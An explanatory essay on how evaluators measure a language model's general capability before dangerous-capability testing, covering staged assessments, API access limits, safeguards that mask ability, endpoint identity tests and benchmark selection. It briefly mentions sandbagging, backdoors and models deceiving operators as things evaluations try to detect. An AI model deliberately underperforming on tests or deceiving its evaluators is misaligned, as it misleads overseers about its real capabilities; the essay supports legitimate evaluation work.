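# Measuring a language model's general capability before testing it for dangerous capabilities

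## Why general capability is measured first

A general capability baseline is an estimate of a language model's ability in broad areas such as mathematics, programming and science. Evaluators usually measure it before they test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then on examples and feedback that make it a usable assistant. With tools such as a command line or a web browser, it can also work as an agent that carries out tasks with many steps. Most outsiders use such a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's reply, while the model stays on those servers. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers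 that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

Evaluators usually measure the baseline with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, got 91.4% of the questions right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 95.5%.

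A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower than a general one and tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specific thing that could cause severe harm. Evaluators usually look at chemical and biological weapons (often together with radiological and nuclear ones), cyberattack, automated AI research, and loss of control, meaning a model that deceives its operators or acts outside their control. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment well does not give anyone the centrifuges needed to do it.

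### From days to months

Developers run the broad tests first mostly because the focused ones quickly become expensive. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sets out a sequence of relative capability assessment, bottleneck assessment and threat simulation. The later steps cost more but provide stronger evidence.

A relative capability assessment infers a new model's risk by comparing it with a reference model that has already been evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that its developer judged safe to release without special safeguards, the new model should be safe too. The argument also works for a model of roughly equal strength, provided that particular safeguards made the reference model safe and the new model will have the same ones. The assessment relies mostly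 on automated benchmarks, so it takes days and needs little specialist labour. The Frontier Model Forum considers it often sufficient for models behind the frontier and for small updates, but concedes that two models can perform similarly on general tests even when one has improved in the narrow area that matters.

Bottleneck assessment tests that narrow area. Domain experts work through how an attack would unfold and identify the skill that most would-be attackers lack. If they think novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, evaluators test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory protocols. A poor result is reassuring because it indicates that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had access to the model. The assessment requires subject experts, red-teamers who play the attacker, and often a version of the model that is less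 likely to refuse. For a model near a capability threshold (the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards), the Frontier Model Forum says the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, and longer if they find something.

Human expert performance is a common benchmark. If a novice using the model still falls well short of an expert, lack of expertise still limits what the novice can do. This comparison is becoming less useful for written biology tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts on laboratory troubleshooting. Evaluators can hardly rule out a dangerous capability by testing a skill at which the model beats experts, so they have to find out whether skill on written tasks carries over to laboratory work.

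In threat simulation, people, or the model acting alone, rehearse a substantial part of the harmful scenario with safe stand-ins for the dangerous parts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that closely fits this description. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked unguided in a biosafety level 2 laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

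Four people in the model group (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In a post hoc pooled analysis, the average gain in success was about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had picked these models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, but nobody could have predicted such a modest outcome from those scores.

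In that study, just the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions put in almost 18,000 hours, and the paper appeared six months after the laboratory work ended. No developer can run such a study for every release. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from the whole field of available models, then applying the results to representative models.

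The report calls this order a conceptual framework, and in practice assessors often run stages in parallel or return to earlier ones. For instance, a developer might run a human trial early to find out whether its experts identified the right bottleneck. Some developers put precautionary safeguards in place and finish the detailed tests during a limited release. Governments do not always follow the order either. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on a single domain.

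The Frontier Model Forum is describing the practice of its own members, whose products are under test, and it gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to need more safeguards. Its account is still a reasonable guide to what the stages are and roughly what they cost.

### Reasons for starting broad

The most obvious reason to measure general capability first is to save time and money. A large developer trains many models, most of them far less capable than those at the frontier. Some developers skip dangerous-capability assessments for any model trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless it specialises in something like biological sequences. For the rest, a few days of benchmarks can show whether a model warrants weeks of expert testing. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in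 January 2026, makes a similar case for automated benchmarks where time, expertise or money is short, though it acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose. Developers have good reason to err towards testing too many models, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more damage than running extra tests on a harmless one.

Developers can also measure general capability earlier in training. Long before a model can answer exam questions, its developer can track its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next fragment of text in, say, a collection of scientific papers. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A sharp break from the pattern of earlier models gives the developer reason to investigate, and perhaps to tighten security before training ends. The warning is vague because, as the Frontier Model Forum admits, nobody can yet reliably say what a given jump in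 perplexity will mean in the real world.

Measuring general capability first can give evaluators more time, which matters because dangerous capabilities have improved quickly. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's early test suite, Phuong (2024) reported that scores on most of the tests rose by about 20% in the two or three months between two Gemini models. A few weeks of elicitation, or trying to get a model's best performance, added roughly another 30%. The tests were meant to give warning some time before a capability became critical, and gains of that size shorten the warning period.

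A reader learns little from a bare score of 91%, but a comparison with a known model is more useful. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's general capabilities were similar overall to those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. GPT-5.2 had been public for half a year by the time of this finding, so whatever its users and testers had learned about it was at least weak evidence about GLM-5.2.

The baseline also helps to catch errors in the focused tests. If a model writes excellent code and handles graduate-level science but fails elementary questions about computer security, the failure needs explaining. The model may have refused to answer, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The harness, the software that hands out the tasks and scores the answers, may also have broken. Without the baseline, the low score would look like evidence that the model lacks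 dangerous security skills.

### Who uses the baseline

A developer that is still training a model has the most options. It can test successive snapshots of the model, compare versions that refuse more or fewer requests, and change its plans based on the results. It has to decide whether to run the expensive tests on the model being trained, and how soon.

An invited evaluator tests a model before release, under an agreement with the developer. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that houses CAISI, lists memoranda that give CAISI privileged access to models before and after deployment and waive the terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. The institute separates general evaluations in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics from national-security evaluations in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. For an invited evaluator, the baseline is partly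 an independent check on the developer's claims. Privileged access also affects how capability is measured. In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI switched off the American reference models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and get closer to the models' full ability.

An outside evaluator tests a model after its release, with whatever access the public has. CAISI was in this position with GLM-5.2, but it could run the model on its own servers because the developer had published the weights. An outsider with only API access cannot do this, and CAISI cautions that tests through an API might give different results, especially on safeguards. CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out. Once a model has been released, the remaining decisions are whether it warrants a focused test, in which domain, and whether anyone needs a warning in the meantime.

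### What the answer covers

A baseline can show roughly how strong a model is, which known models it resembles, whether it is much stronger than its predecessors, and whether a later result looks implausible. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ran 12 general benchmarks on 18 models before testing them in seven risk areas. On a 2024 mathematics competition, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 6.7%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 86.7%. Anyone planning further tests would want to know about that gap before treating the two models alike.

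The risk results did not simply follow the ranking. None of the models crossed the laboratory's early-warning line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. The models date from mid-2025, so these results are weak evidence about today's models, but they illustrate why a general capability level cannot replace a separate judgment in each domain.

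*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes capability from risk and criticizes the habit of treating test results alone as a measure of risk. Risk also depends on who has the model, what else they have, and which barriers remain, and a general capability score doesn't measure any of these.

A general capability score also provides little information about how safely a model behaves. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone on a user's behalf. It compared their success at ordinary tasks with how often they chose a safe action at a risky moment, counting only the cases in which they produced a relevant action. The correlation was 0.239, but with only eight models that estimate is very imprecise (a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.81). The individual cases are more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.0% of the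 ordinary tasks and chose safely 88.0% of the time, while another model completed 52.8% and chose safely 31.4% of the time. An evaluator who had seen only the ordinary scores would have thought the two models were nearly identical. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has accordingly proposed pairing capability triggers, which are scores fixed in advance that start deeper testing, with separate safety benchmarks.

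Outside evaluators are in the hardest position, which the worked examples illustrate with Model X, a fictional model from a fictional developer. The developer sells access to Model X through an API but keeps the weights secret. It has published a handful of benchmark scores and a short description of its safety testing, and it has made no arrangement with outside evaluators. A small team with an ordinary customer account and a limited budget wants to know how capable Model X is and whether to spend the rest of that budget testing it for dangerous capabilities.

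## What an API shows and what it hides

The team testing Model X has only requests and replies to work with. A request contains a prompt and a few settings. A reply contains text, a code for why the model stopped, and a count of tokens. Tokens are the short fragments of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token. The public documentation of OpenAI and of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows roughly what an ordinary customer could expect in November 2026.

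### Settings and outputs

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. Temperature makes that draw more or less random, and top-p limits it to the most likely tokens. Evaluators used to set temperature to zero to make their runs easier to repeat, but the strongest models no longer allow it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove both settings whenever a model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model, always reasons. The same rule applies to log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model gave each token. Some smaller models, such as GPT-6 Luna, can run without reasoning, but an evaluator who turns it off is measuring a weaker configuration. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a software vendor's notes on Claude Opus 5, lists the sampling settings as unsupported for that model too, along with prefill,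 which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it.

Losing log-probabilities mostly costs money, because an evaluator has to pay for repeated runs instead. Suppose a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions without reasoning and has an 80% chance of getting each one right. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can read that 80% off directly. Without them, random sampling alone gives a single run a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and averaging ten runs reduces that to 0.9. Log-probabilities would help less with a model that reasons first, because most of the randomness then comes from which line of reasoning it writes.

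Customers can still control how much effort a model puts into reasoning. Astra has five effort levels, from low to max. Anthropic has a similar scale, but its *Models overview* lists a default of high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a comparison at default settings runs Fable 5.2 at a higher level. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes effort as soft guidance, and current Claude models vary how much they reason from one request to the next, even at a given level. Older Claude models accepted a fixed budget of reasoning tokens, but newer ones reject it. Evaluators can at least see how many of the billed tokens were used for reasoning, because the API includes that number in its reply, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

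Anthropic returns at most a summary of the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A different model writes the summary, and on recent Claude models the customer has to ask for it. An evaluator who wants to know why a model failed can therefore read only a paraphrase of its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a prompt that requests a scratchpad section or a reasoning field can trigger a refusal, and Anthropic charges for that refusal. Older benchmark prompts often include such requests, so an old test harness could collect refusals on harmless arithmetic.

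Harnesses that edit the earlier parts of a long conversation as it grows may also need rewriting. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says the API checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed since the model produced that block, and tells customers to add to a conversation without editing what is already there.

On the other hand, an outsider can test these models as agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search, a code interpreter, a hosted command line and computer use among the model's tools, and the model can take in more than 900,000 tokens at once. Customers cannot fine-tune it, which would mean training it further on their own examples. The lowest published usage tier allows a million tokens a minute. Output costs $50 per million tokens at the standard rate, so using the full allowance for output would cost $3,000 an hour. A small team will run out of money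 long before the rate limit becomes a problem.

An API can ignore a setting without returning an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, warns that it does this with temperature and top-p for Claude Sonnet 5. Until 22 June 2026, it also ignored its own reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so anyone who used that setting to compare low and high effort was testing the same configuration twice. The Model X team can check whether the effort setting works by sending twenty hard questions at the lowest and highest effort and comparing the reasoning-token counts.

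### How much access evaluators get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator's position along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, an evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as log-probabilities, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on their own examples. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) and the gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would change the output. The developer can also share information about the training data, the deployment configuration, its own test results and the safety measures, each in minimal,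 substantial or comprehensive detail. The time evaluators get with the model before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, and they consider it suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information and suits a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information and suits cases where the decision to deploy depends on the results. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose the three levels as a way to fill that gap, though they concede that the code is open to other readings.

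Even AL1 gives an evaluator far more than a customer gets. It includes access before release, snapshots from different points in training, a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse, the chain of thought, a way to turn off the separate safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, and at least 20 business days. An ordinary API account falls below AL1, in the category the paper calls "no external access before deployment". Charnock and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate a model reliably with that access, because deployed safeguards can hide the full extent of its abilities and rate limits may keep samples too small for statistical significance. Astra's published prices and limits suggest that rate limits are now the smaller problem, at least for a baseline.

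Invited evaluators can also be short of time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, build a harness suited to the model or rerun what failed. Outsiders have no such deadline after release, but by then the public is already using the model.

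The precedents that Charnock and colleagues cite for fine-tuning and log-probabilities at AL2 date from 2023. Astra's customers get neither, so in this respect an outsider testing OpenAI's best model has less to work with than the paper's account of the "state of the art" might suggest. Each missing form of access affects a measurement differently:

| Missing access | What the customer has instead | Cost to the measurement |
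|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Levels of reasoning effort | Runs vary more, so the evaluator has to repeat them |
| Log-probabilities | Sampled text | The same precision takes more runs |
| Raw chain of thought | A summary or nothing | A refusal, a slip or deliberate underperformance is harder to tell from a real limit |
| A version without refusals and classifiers | The deployed product | Scores in biology and cybersecurity may fall far below the model's ability |
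| Fine-tuning | Prompts and tools | Abilities that a little training would bring out stay hidden |
| Activations and gradients | Nothing | The evaluator cannot look inside the model for sandbagging or for backdoors, behaviours that only a particular input sets off |
| Snapshots from training | The finished model | The evaluator cannot see how ability grew during training |
| Details of the training data | A general description at best | Contamination is harder to rule out |
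| The developer's full test results | Selected scores | The evaluator cannot easily tell whether a low score comes from a poor harness |
| Access before release | Access from launch day | Warnings arrive after the public has the model |

### When the product is weaker than the model

The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. A customer who tests it on hard security tasks is therefore measuring the safeguards as well as the model, and could record a very low score even if the model is excellent at such tasks. Neither of OpenAI's two customer pages lists a setting that removes this restriction. OpenAI also monitors Astra's activity for misalignment and raises alerts when it considers them necessary, so tests that encourage misbehavior may draw attention to a team's account.

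Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers that can decline a request and Claude Mythos 5 without them, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. On a support page, Anthropic describes the safeguards on Fable 5 and 5.1 as "designed to block access to Mythos-level capabilities". It tells users to expect frequent interventions on cybersecurity work and says the classifiers also catch a large fraction of the biology questions it considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and drug design. AWS's model card, *Claude Fable 5.1*, warns of materially higher refusal rates than on earlier Claude models. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, however, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the safeguards don't affect most requests.

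These classifiers affect some parts of a general baseline more than others. They are unlikely to block mathematics problems, and the developer wants customers to have the model's full mathematical ability, so a mathematics score obtained through the API is probably close to what the model can do. The same is true of most ordinary programming. Scores on the biology questions in a science benchmark are more doubtful. So are scores on machine-learning engineering tasks, because Anthropic also blocks a narrow set of requests about developing frontier language models. The API is therefore likely to understate ability most in the fields that a dangerous-capability evaluation would examine.

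### Which model is answering

A score applies to one version of a model, but the name in an API request doesn't always identify which version. OpenAI's API reference lists versions of GPT-4o dated August and November 2024 alongside the undated name. For Astra, it lists a single snapshot without a date. OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but if it changed the model under that name, customers would have no earlier snapshot to request.

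Anthropic is more explicit, promising in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID stands for fixed weights and a fixed configuration, and that an updated model gets a new ID. The short names of models before Claude 4.6 are an exception, since they point to the latest dated version. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, all of which can change under the same ID and occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly. On 6 August 2026, for example, Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Fable 5 and 5.1 on its own platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. In the meantime, the same model could refuse different biology questions depending on who hosted it.

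When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a customer who has turned on Anthropic's fallback option gets a reply from another Claude model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The blocked questions are concentrated in biology and security, so an evaluator who doesn't check which model answered could report Opus 4.8's ability in those fields as Fable 5's. Each reply includes the name of the model that wrote it, and the harness should save that field every time, because after a fallback the API can send later turns straight to the substitute for about an hour with nothing else in the conversation to mark the switch.

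*Anthropic Reverses Fable 5's Hidden Safety Policy*, a short news brief from Tech Jack Solutions and a weak source, says Anthropic made this fallback visible on 11 June 2026, after apologising for having disclosed it only in a long technical document. If that is right, evaluators should be suspicious of scores from the model's first days.

Turning fallback off creates a different problem, because a refused task then typically scores zero, just like a task the model tried and failed. UK AISI warns of this in *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for its Inspect harness. Inspect can raise an error instead. Anthropic's classifiers also report a category in the reply, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal share the same stop code, and that the category identifies the classifier. Evaluators need these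 fields to separate refusals from inability, though the fields aren't enough on their own.

Finally, the provider may retire the model. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Every request to a retired model fails, so people outside the company can no longer rerun the baseline and can check it only from the saved prompts, settings and raw replies.

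### Testing an endpoint statistically

Many third-party companies host open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. A host can save money by quantizing the weights, which means storing them with less numerical precision. It can also fine-tune the model or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. All of these alter the output, and the host may not disclose them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. A single pair of answers tells the evaluator almost nothing, because a model with random sampling rarely writes the same long answer twice. The test therefore compares whole collections, using a quantity called the maximum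 mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent answers from the endpoint, y and y′ are independent answers from the trusted copy, E is an average, and k is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two strings are. If both sources serve the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the three terms cancel. With a suitable kernel, the terms leave a positive remainder if the models differ. A common way to check whether chance could explain the remainder is to shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

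With an average of only 10 answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration tried by Gao and colleagues about three times in four (median power 77.4%). They then checked commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of 31 served something different from Meta's published weights. A test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged only one or two of 31 faithful endpoints, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. Some of the altered endpoints may have performed just as well on a benchmark, but an evaluator who picked a host at random that summer had roughly a one-in-three chance of testing an altered model.

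Closed models have a similar problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known commercial models. It uses fingerprinting, which identifies a model from characteristic features of its replies, and then applies the test from Gao and colleagues as an independent check on three services. This check covers eight model configurations and four benchmarks, two of ordinary ability and two of harmful requests. At the 5% level, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 from one service both differed from OpenAI's own on competition mathematics and on GPQA, which agrees with the fingerprinting results. According to the paper, passing the test does not guarantee that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts and sample the auditor used.

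The test needs a trusted copy of the model, and no copy of Model X exists outside the developer's servers. The team can still test a reseller against the developer's API, or the API today against the same API last month. If the team saves ten answers to each of forty prompts on the first day and repeats this on the last, it can detect many changes in between. It cannot find out whether the developer was serving the advertised model on the first day.

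A pass is useful evidence that nothing changed, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that something changed while it was testing the model, and that the test for changes catches a change 77.4% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance of an undetected change falls to about 6%. After a failure, the chance that something changed rises to about 79%, which is enough to justify rerunning part of the baseline.

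### What downloadable weights add

Published weights remove most of these doubts about identity. An evaluator can verify the file, keep it indefinitely, and rerun the same tests years later under the same settings. CAISI had the published weights when it tested GLM-5.2. With a local copy, the evaluator can also read log-probabilities and activations, fully control sampling, and test the model without a hosted classifier in front of it. If the model refuses, the evaluator can fine-tune it on examples of compliance and test it again. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for models that users can modify, because the relevant abilities include any that a user could bring out with some further training.

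Weights don't come with the training data or the developer's internal results, and running a large model takes expensive hardware. The model may also differ from the version most people use, because a host can add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), tools and filters. An evaluator who wants to know how the hosted version behaves still has to test that version.

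### Whether black-box access is enough

Charnock and colleagues rely heavily on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), whose argument they describe as follows. The space of possible inputs is far too large to cover by sampling, so a black-box result depends on which prompts the evaluator thought to try. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). White-box access lets an evaluator search more directly, by altering activations, probing internal representations or fine-tuning the model until a latent ability shows. Developers can protect their secrets by letting auditors use these tools through a controlled interface or on site, without handing over the weights.

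Casper also co-wrote the Charnock paper, so the two are hardly independent endorsements. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for its benefits comes from open models. The size of the gain on a frontier system is therefore uncertain, though it's hard to see why looking inside a model would stop being useful just because the model is closed.

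*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for black-box testing, but defends it only as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, carry fewer of the risks of deeper access, and give evidence about the actual system. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for a commercial API in 2026. The guarantee holds only for the requests an auditor sent on a particular day, because a new classifier can change the outcome the following week.

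A defender of API-only baselines could concede that black-box access can't rule an ability out, but argue that it is enough to set a lower bound and make comparisons. The claim about a lower bound is mostly right. If Model X solves a hard programming problem through the API, it can solve that problem. An evaluator with white-box access can do everything that black-box access allows, so the best score with more access can only be equal or higher. But the bound fails if the model had memorised the answer, found it with a search tool, or passed the question to another model.

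Comparisons between models are less reliable. Refusals, poor prompts or low effort can push a model's measured score below its true ceiling, and the comparison is distorted if this shortfall is larger for one model than for the other. Suppose Model X and a reference model could both solve 80% of a set of biology problems, but safeguards block a tenth of the problems Model X could solve and none of those the reference model could solve. The team would record 72% against 80% and conclude that Model X is weaker. The comparison is sound only if the shortfalls are about the same, which is plausible for mathematics at matched effort but implausible for virology.

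Evaluators can use an API to establish a lower bound on Model X's capability. Combined with a well-measured reference, that is enough to show that Model X is at least as strong as a model that needed safeguards. Clearing Model X through a relative capability assessment requires an upper bound. An API baseline can therefore give good grounds for testing further but much weaker grounds for stopping, which are weakest in biology and cybersecurity.

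Even white-box access would leave some doubt. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on security tasks and still sees it fail has much better evidence of inability than one who only wrote prompts, but someone else might know a better method. Charnock and colleagues therefore speak of a "more reliable" upper bound. The Model X team cannot get such a bound through its customer account. If the model does poorly on security questions, the team can report only that the public product did not solve them on those dates and at those settings.

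## Choosing and running the benchmarks

The Model X team should choose its benchmark questions and settings before it sees any results. Either choice can change a score by more than the gap between two models ranked next to each other.

Government bodies have published step-by-step guidance for this work. NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI opened for comment until the end of March 2026, covers selecting benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, builds on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is for third-party evaluators. The paper tells them to start by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. The Model X team wants to know how Model X compares with models that others have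 already tested for dangerous capabilities, so it picks its reference models from that group.

### Criteria for a benchmark

The Frontier Model Forum looks for benchmarks that correlate strongly with ability in other fields, so that evaluators can infer something about fields they have not tested exhaustively. It also looks for benchmarks with low saturation, which still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Results should stay consistent when the wording changes, so the Forum suggests asking for the same knowledge in several ways.

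Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026 version) calls for benchmarks that aren't saturated, meaning that the best models typically score below 70%. Each benchmark must measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It must also have enough prompts to allow for the randomness in a model's answers.

The two rules on saturation suit different evaluators. Microsoft screens its own most advanced models for signs of something new, so it needs room above the best existing score. A fixed number is also hard to dispute afterwards. But the 70% rule would exclude a benchmark on which the best models score 85% and middling ones 40%, even though it could be ideal for Model X, which may be far from the frontier. The team should follow the Frontier Model Forum and ask whether a benchmark separates the models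 it wants to compare.

Strong models are hard to rank on a saturated benchmark such as GPQA Diamond. CAISI's scores of 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5 differ by about eight of the benchmark's 198 questions. If each score came from a single run, the difference would have a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so the 4.1-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The rules on variance also address separate problems, with Microsoft's covering randomness in a model's answers and the Frontier Model Forum's covering the phrasing of questions. An evaluator needs to follow both, because a thousand questions written in one template can all have the same formatting fault.

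Microsoft has no rule on correlation, but it describes the abilities it tests as precursors of dangerous ones. NAAIMES warns that evaluators who want software to do the grading tend to pick abilities that software can grade, and may end up measuring a convenient substitute for the ability they care about.

### An example suite

Microsoft tests six precursor abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long-context reasoning, spatial understanding, autonomy with planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. The Model X team needs one benchmark for each, with tasks it can obtain. It wants to avoid tasks in biology and security, where safeguards could lower the scores.

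That rules out some obvious candidates, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the problems as unpublished, so the team cannot run them itself. OpenAI also reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, the hardest part. The current version of Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points.

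A suite that the team could run might look like this:

| Ability | Benchmark | What a task asks of the model | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | ARC-AGI-3, public games | Work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar grid game without instructions, then finish it in few moves | How the harness handles memory |
| Scientific and mathematical reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, text-only mathematics and physics questions | Answer a specialist's question with a short, checkable answer | Errors in the answer key |
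| Long-context reasoning | GraphWalks | Read a very long list of links between points and name every point a given number of steps from the start | Whether the list is long enough to cause mistakes |
| Spatial understanding | VSI-Bench | Answer questions about distances, directions and routes after watching a video of a room | Whether Model X accepts video or still frames |
| Autonomy, planning and tool use | Toolathlon | Complete an office task across several applications, after which a script checks the result | Broken tools or accounts |
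| Advanced software engineering | GSO | Make a real code library run about as fast as an expert's improvement did, without breaking it | Whether the hardware gives steady timings |

Toolathlon is close to Microsoft's line between an ability and an application because its tasks are office chores. But it tests the skill of carrying out a plan over many tool calls, which is general enough to justify keeping the benchmark. GraphWalks is unusual in that the team can generate new lists of any length, and so can make the test harder as models improve.

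ARC-AGI-3 still clearly separates recent models. On the same basic harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark's games test whether an agent can explore, build a model of its surroundings, set itself a goal and plan. About 500 members of the public played the games first to give a human baseline.

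The other five benchmarks are candidates, and the team should test them before paying for a full run because published scores go out of date quickly. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The team can run a strong and a weak reference model on thirty tasks from each candidate. If both models score above about 90%, or both score below about 10%, the team should choose a different benchmark. Thirty tasks give only a rough score, but that is enough to show when a benchmark is too easy for both models.

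Cost also limits the choice of benchmarks. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on Astra's best run with the basic harness. A small team would have to use a few of the 25 public games and accept a wide margin of error. If it cannot afford to test all six abilities, it could start with software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, the three that NIST lists for CAISI's general evaluations.

### Flawed tasks

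A benchmark can meet all these criteria and still mark some correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. OpenAI built this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and discarding the flawed ones.

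The screening of SWE-bench Verified missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One task, for example, was to make a diagram tool show type information. Its tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one task's description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

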